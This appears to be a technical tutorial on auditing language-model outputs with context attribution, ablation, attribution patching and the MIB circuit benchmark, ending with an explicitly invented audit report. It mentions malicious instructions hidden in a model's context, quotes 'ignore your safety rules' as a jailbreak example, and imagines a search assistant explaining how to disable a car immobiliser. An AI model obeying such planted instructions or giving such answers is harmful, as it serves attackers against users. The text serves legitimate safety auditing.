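Rollout can also fail this test. If we insert a neutral token at the start of the three-token example, with uniform attention and 12 layers as before, rollout gives the new token 92%, and the old first token's share falls from 94% to 6%. Many models begin every prompt with a special marker, which would stay in first position, so the auditor should try several insertion points. A method that only counted alarming words would pass this test but fail the randomisation test, because its scores would never change.

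Repeating the attribution with a different baseline shows how much the result depends on the baseline. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) say in *MIB* that the replacement input largely defines the task. One of their prompts is "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to", which the model should complete with "Mary". If the baseline replaces a name with a random one, the attribution explains why the model chose Mary over a random person, rather than why it chose Mary over John. When two baselines give different scores, both sets can therefore be correct, because each explains a different comparison.

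### Removing random subsets

ContextCite, the method Cohen-Wang and colleagues introduced, estimates the effects of all the units together:

1. Draw random subsets of the context, keeping each sentence with probability ½.
2. Run the model on each subset and record the probability p of the original answer, converted to log(p / (1 − p)).
3. Fit a linear model that predicts this number from which sentences are present, with a penalty that sets most weights to zero.
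4. Use the weights as the scores.

The penalty helps because an answer usually depends on only a few sentences. In one example, 32 runs were enough for a context of 98 sentences, while leave-one-out would need 98 runs. On three datasets of questions and news summaries, ContextCite with 32 runs matched or beat leave-one-out, attention, gradient and text-similarity scores. When Cohen-Wang and colleagues hid malicious instructions in the context, ContextCite ranked them first more than 95% of the time.

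The linear model can be wrong, so researchers test it on new random subsets of the sentences. They add up the sentence weights in each subset, then compute the rank correlation between these sums and the actual probabilities across subsets. An auditor can do the same for a single prompt by running the model a few more times.

If the fit used every subset and no penalty, a sentence's weight would be its Banzhaf value, which is its average marginal contribution over all subsets of the other sentences. The Banzhaf value satisfies the null player, symmetry and additivity axioms but not efficiency. Suppose the payoff is 1 if the answer is harmful and 0 otherwise, and any one of ten copies of an instruction is enough to make the answer harmful. A copy then matters only when the other nine are missing, which happens in one of their 512 possible subsets. Each copy has a Banzhaf value of 1/512, compared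 with a Shapley value of 1/10. A penalty could easily set such a small weight to zero, which is another reason to score repeated passages as a group.

### Reducing the cost

Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025), in *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, train AT2 to predict the effects of removing passages. AT2 scores a passage by a weighted sum of the attention it receives from each head, and learns the head weights from removals on 2,000 examples. Training takes about 64,000 runs of the model, but each attribution then takes less than half the time of one run. Including training, AT2 requires less computation than ContextCite with 32 runs per attribution after about 2,000 attributions.

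AT2 was about as accurate as methods that run many removals for each example, even for a model on which average attention did badly. It can also attribute an answer to a reasoning model's own earlier steps. But AT2 predicts the effect of removing passages without removing them, so an auditor still has to remove the ones it ranks highest to test the attribution.

Long conversations multiply the computation that intervention requires. *Tokengeist* (2026) traces influence back through a conversation between a user and an agent, one step at a time. This improved ContextCite's results for every model tested, but each call took 64 runs over the conversation, compared with one for attention-based scores. *AttriBoT* (2024) speeds up leave-one-out, for instance by substituting a smaller model for the one under study, but found that smaller substitutes gave less faithful scores.

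A theoretical result from November 2026 goes further. Liaw, Mehta and colleagues (2026), in *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution*, estimate every leave-one-out value with a number of runs that doesn't depend on the length of the prompt. They let each token be partly masked, by an amount from 0 to 1, and treat the target as a smooth function of these amounts. Derivatives in random directions then give estimates of the function's Taylor series. For an error of about ε, the number of runs grows in proportion to

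√(log(1/ε)) / ε

Liaw and colleagues also prove that no method with the same access to the model can do better by more than a constant factor. The guarantee requires the higher-order terms of the series to shrink quickly. The only experiment used 12 passages and a model with 1 billion parameters, and they say that removing each passage in turn might have been faster there. The method also has the same problem with interchangeable passages as leave-one-out.

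### Whether an answer came from a document

A model may have memorized a fact in training that also appears in a document, so deleting the document doesn't show whether the model copied the fact from it. In *Cited but Unused*, Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026) replace a value in the documents, usually a date, with a false one and ask the question again. If the model gives the false value, it used the documents, and if it repeats the original value, it relied on memory. Across six models with up to 14 billion parameters, between 1.2% and 15.7% of the answers came from memory, and the larger models usually cited a document for these answers too.

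They then used AUROC to test whether deletion scores could distinguish the two kinds of answer. AUROC is the probability that a score ranks a random answer of one kind above a random answer of the other, where 0.5 is chance. Leave-one-out achieved 0.54 to 0.67, and ContextCite, tested on one model, achieved 0.507. The scores worked as intended, but they measure how much a passage raises the probability of an answer, which is different from where the answer came from. If a model repeats a dangerous recipe from a web page, an auditor checking whether the page supplied it should change a detail of the recipe rather than delete the page.

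Substitution has a baseline problem too, because the result depends on which false value is used. Qwen2.5-7B gave 4.6% of its answers from memory when the false date was 2 to 5 years off, 8.2% at 18 to 40 years and 16.3% at 120 to 200 years. An earlier version of the test left the true date visible in some titles, which roughly doubled the measured rates.

### Token-level Shapley estimates

*TokenShapley* computes exact Shapley values for individual tokens, in time that grows with the square of their number. This is possible because the payoff comes from a simpler model. For each token in the context, the method stores a vector representing the preceding words. To explain a token in the answer, it finds the stored vectors most similar to the answer so far and takes a vote among the tokens that followed them in the context. The payoff is 1 if the vote favours the token that the language model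 produced, and 0 otherwise.

TokenShapley improved the accuracy of token-level attribution by 11–23% on two benchmarks that test whether a method finds the supporting text. But its Shapley axioms hold for the vote, not for the language model. A context token can raise the payoff only if it matches the answer token exactly. If the answer begins with "Sure", the words "ignore your safety rules" can't get a positive score, even if they caused the model to comply. The method is therefore better suited to finding where a name or number appears in a document than to explaining a jailbreak.

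### Gradient approximations to ablation

To test components inside the model, researchers often use activation patching. They run the model on one prompt, replace a component's value with its value from a second prompt, and measure the change in the target M. Testing every component takes one run for each. Even GPT-2, a small model, has about 10,000 edges between its components, according to *Beyond Patching* (2026).

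Attribution patching estimates all the effects from a single gradient. For a component with value a, and a replacement that changes it by δ:

true effect = M(a + δ) − M(a)

estimate = (gradient of M at a) · δ

Attribution patching takes two forward passes and one backward pass, according to the survey *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025). Edge attribution patching applies the same method to an edge from u to v, multiplying the change in u's output by the gradient with respect to v's input.

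The estimate fails when the gradient changes between the two values. For y = min(1, 2u) at u = 1, the gradient is 0, although setting u to 0 would lower y from 1 to 0. The integrated-gradients version avoids this error by averaging the gradient over a series of inputs between the two prompts.

Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, correct the estimate with the second derivative, or Hessian, H:

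corrected estimate = (gradient · δ) + ½ δᵀHδ

For M(a) = a², a = 1 and δ = −1, the first-order estimate is −2, the correction is +1 and the true effect is −1. Dividing the size of the correction by the size of the first-order estimate gives a reliability score, here ½. A score close to 1 means that the error may be as large as the estimate. First-order estimates take little compute, so an auditor can compute them for every component and correct only those with a high score.

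Most of the error came from how the rest of the network responded to the change, and very little from the component's own curvature. A correction using only the component's curvature produced errors above 750%. Applying the full correction in five smaller steps reduced the error on Llama-3.1-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model, by up to 82%. Zhang and Wang estimate that integrated gradients would need about 25 GPU-days per task at that size. A single correction doesn't help with min(1, 2u), because the first and second derivatives are both 0 at u = 1, but intermediate steps reach the part of the function where the gradient is 2.

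### The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark

The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (MIB) compares methods for finding a circuit, meaning the part of a model's graph that performs a task. Mueller and colleagues keep the circuit intact, give everything else its value from a counterfactual prompt and measure

faithfulness = [m(circuit) − m(empty)] / [m(full model) − m(empty)]

Here m is the logit of the right answer minus the logit of the counterfactual's answer. If m is 5 for the full model, 1 when everything is replaced and 4 for the circuit, the faithfulness is 3/4.

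They repeat this for circuits with 0.1% to 100% of the edges and summarise the results in two ways. The circuit performance ratio (CPR) is the area under the faithfulness curve, so higher is better. The circuit-model distance (CMD) is the area between the curve and 1, so 0 is best. A circuit with a faithfulness of 1.2 performs the task more strongly than the full model does, perhaps because it leaves out components that oppose the answer. This improves the CPR but worsens the CMD. An auditor who wants to explain a harmful answer should use CMD, because components that opposed the harm are part of the explanation.

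Attribution patching and its variants performed best in the 2025 paper, along with methods that train a mask to select edges. The tasks were arithmetic, two kinds of multiple-choice question, and completing sentences with the right name. None involved refusals or harmful requests, and the largest model had 8 billion parameters, so the ranking may not hold for an audit.

Later work improved the results mostly by removing unstable scores. *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task* (Nikankin, Arad and colleagues, 2025) recomputes the scores on resampled sets of prompts and keeps the edges whose scores are consistent. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025), which reviews the entries to a competition on MIB, reports that combining several methods and filtering out unstable components worked particularly well. An auditor can do something similar by rewording the prompt several times and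 discarding components that score highly for only one wording.

*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) replaced the gradients in MIB's integrated-gradients methods with relevance propagation and found that this also worked well for edges. *Prune, Interpret, Evaluate (PIE)* (Chen, He and Mesgarani, 2026) compared methods for scoring the features of cross-layer transcoders, which are the units in many attribution graphs. With 50 features and Llama-3.2-1B, a form of attribution patching did better than relevance propagation on the name task, with a mean faithfulness of 0.27 compared with 0.15. But the results varied by about 0.17 between prompts, and the gap shrank as the number of features grew, so neither method is clearly better in general.

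### Why ablation is an imperfect standard

All these tests treat the effect of an intervention as the correct answer, but a changed model or prompt may behave in ways the original never would. Deleting a sentence can leave a pronoun with nothing to refer to, and setting a neuron to zero can create a state that never occurs in normal use. Mueller and colleagues prefer values from a counterfactual prompt because the component actually takes those values. Even then, the combination of values may be unrealistic, since the patched component's value comes from one prompt and its neighbours' values come from another.

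A model can also detect the intervention, which changes the content of its answer. When Abbas and colleagues planted false dates, 140 of Qwen2.5-14B's answers, about a quarter, gave the false date but also included the true one and an objection to the source. Only one of Qwen2.5-7B's answers did this. It may happen more often with larger models, but Abbas and colleagues didn't test any.

When a component is removed, other components can also hide its effect by compensating, which researchers call self-repair. In a network with h1 = 1, h2 = max(0, 1 − h1) and y = h1 + h2, h2 is normally 0 and h1 supplies the whole output of 1. Setting h1 to 0 raises h2 to 1, so y stays at 1 and the ablation effect of h1 is zero.

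That zero is the right answer for an auditor who asks whether the output would have occurred without h1, and a developer can correctly infer from it that deleting h1 won't repair the model. It is wrong only as an account of what produced the output in the original run. Removing h1 while holding h2 at 0 would show h1's direct effect of 1, but the intact network can never be in that state.

When Chen, He and Mesgarani replaced features one at a time, on average only about 185 features in Gemma-2-2B and 255 in Llama-3.2-1B had any effect. The researchers attribute the other features' lack of effect to redundancy and compensation. Compensation would rarely cancel an effect exactly, so rounding or a cut-off in the procedure may also explain some of the zeros. Ablation therefore couldn't rank the features that showed no effect, and beyond about 200 features it was no better than choosing at random.

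The gradient-based scores could still rank the features. On the name task with Llama-3.2-1B, the researchers kept only the selected features and measured the KL divergence between the resulting next-token probabilities and the original model's, where lower is better. Keeping 200 features instead of 50 lowered the divergence from 1.33 to 0.85 with gradient scores, but only from 1.26 to 1.22 with single-feature ablation. Many of the gradient scores would have looked wrong if checked against single ablations, even though they selected the better set of 200 features.

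### Joint ablation and its limits

Removing several units together can reveal effects that single removals miss. If E is the fall in the target after a removal, the interaction between units i and j is

interaction = E(i and j) − E(i) − E(j)

The interaction between two sentences is the effect of removing both minus the effects of removing each one alone. It is 1 − 0 − 0 = 1 if each sentence is sufficient for a harmful answer, and 1 − 1 − 1 = −1 if both are necessary. Joint removal therefore distinguishes the two cases, whereas Shapley values give each sentence 1/2 in both.

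Chen and colleagues apply the same idea by restoring features instead of removing them, so redundant pairs get negative values. A feature for tokens that begin with J had a value of −0.375 with a feature for "Jacob", which suggests that the two carry overlapping information, and +0.156 with a feature for given names, so that pair contributed more together than separately. With 50 features, taking positive interactions into account lowered the divergence from 1.33 to 1.22 in Llama and from 0.91 to 0.82 in Gemma, about the same gain as adding 25 more features.

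The number of combinations limits this approach. With 200 units there are 19,900 pairs and 1,313,400 sets of three. Chen and colleagues test only features close to the selection threshold, each with eight partners. Such shortcuts can miss a backup that appears only after three or more units are removed.

Removing more of the input or model also gives weaker evidence about the cause. Deleting the whole prompt would prevent almost any harmful answer without identifying what caused it, and the more an auditor removes, the less the model's state resembles normal use. The auditor should therefore look for a small set whose removal prevents the answer, and compare the effect with that of removing random sets of the same size. Restoring each member separately then shows whether the whole set had to be removed.

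### What an audit report should state

An audit report should state the target, units, baseline and measure, then every test the auditor ran, including those the attribution failed. It should end with the strongest claim the results support. The following case and its numbers are invented. An assistant that searches the web explains to a user how to disable a car's immobiliser, and the auditor wants to know which retrieved passages were responsible.

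| Item | Entry in the report |
|---|---|
| Target | Share of 200 new answers that a classifier labels harmful, seeing only the answer |
| Units | Eight retrieved passages, with the system prompt and question held fixed |
| Baseline | An unrelated passage of the same length |
| Measure | Linear model fitted to 64 random subsets, with 20 answers for each |
| Highest scores | Passage 6: 39 percentage points; passage 3: 37; next highest: 3 |

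| Test | Harmful answers | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Original prompt | 82% | Starting point |
| Replace passage 6 | 77% | Inconclusive: expected sign, but within sampling error |
| Replace passage 3 | 79% | Inconclusive, for the same reason |
| Replace passages 3 and 6 | 6% | Passed |
| Replace each of the 15 pairs of other passages | 76–85% | Comparison for the previous test |
| Insert a neutral passage | 81% | Passed: it scores 1 point, and the top two stay the same |
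| Randomise the model's weights | 0% | Uninformative: the model writes nonsense |
| Replace passages 3 and 6 with others about car security | 41% | Failed: much of the effect depends on the baseline |

The auditor can claim that, for this prompt, either passage 3 or passage 6 was enough to keep harmful answers at about their usual rate, and that replacing both with unrelated text nearly eliminated them. The results don't support blaming either passage alone, because removing just one made no clear difference. They also don't show that the specific instructions in the two passages explain the whole effect, because other passages about car security still led to harmful answers 41% of the time. The auditor didn't test any internal components, so they can't say which part of the model a developer should repair.
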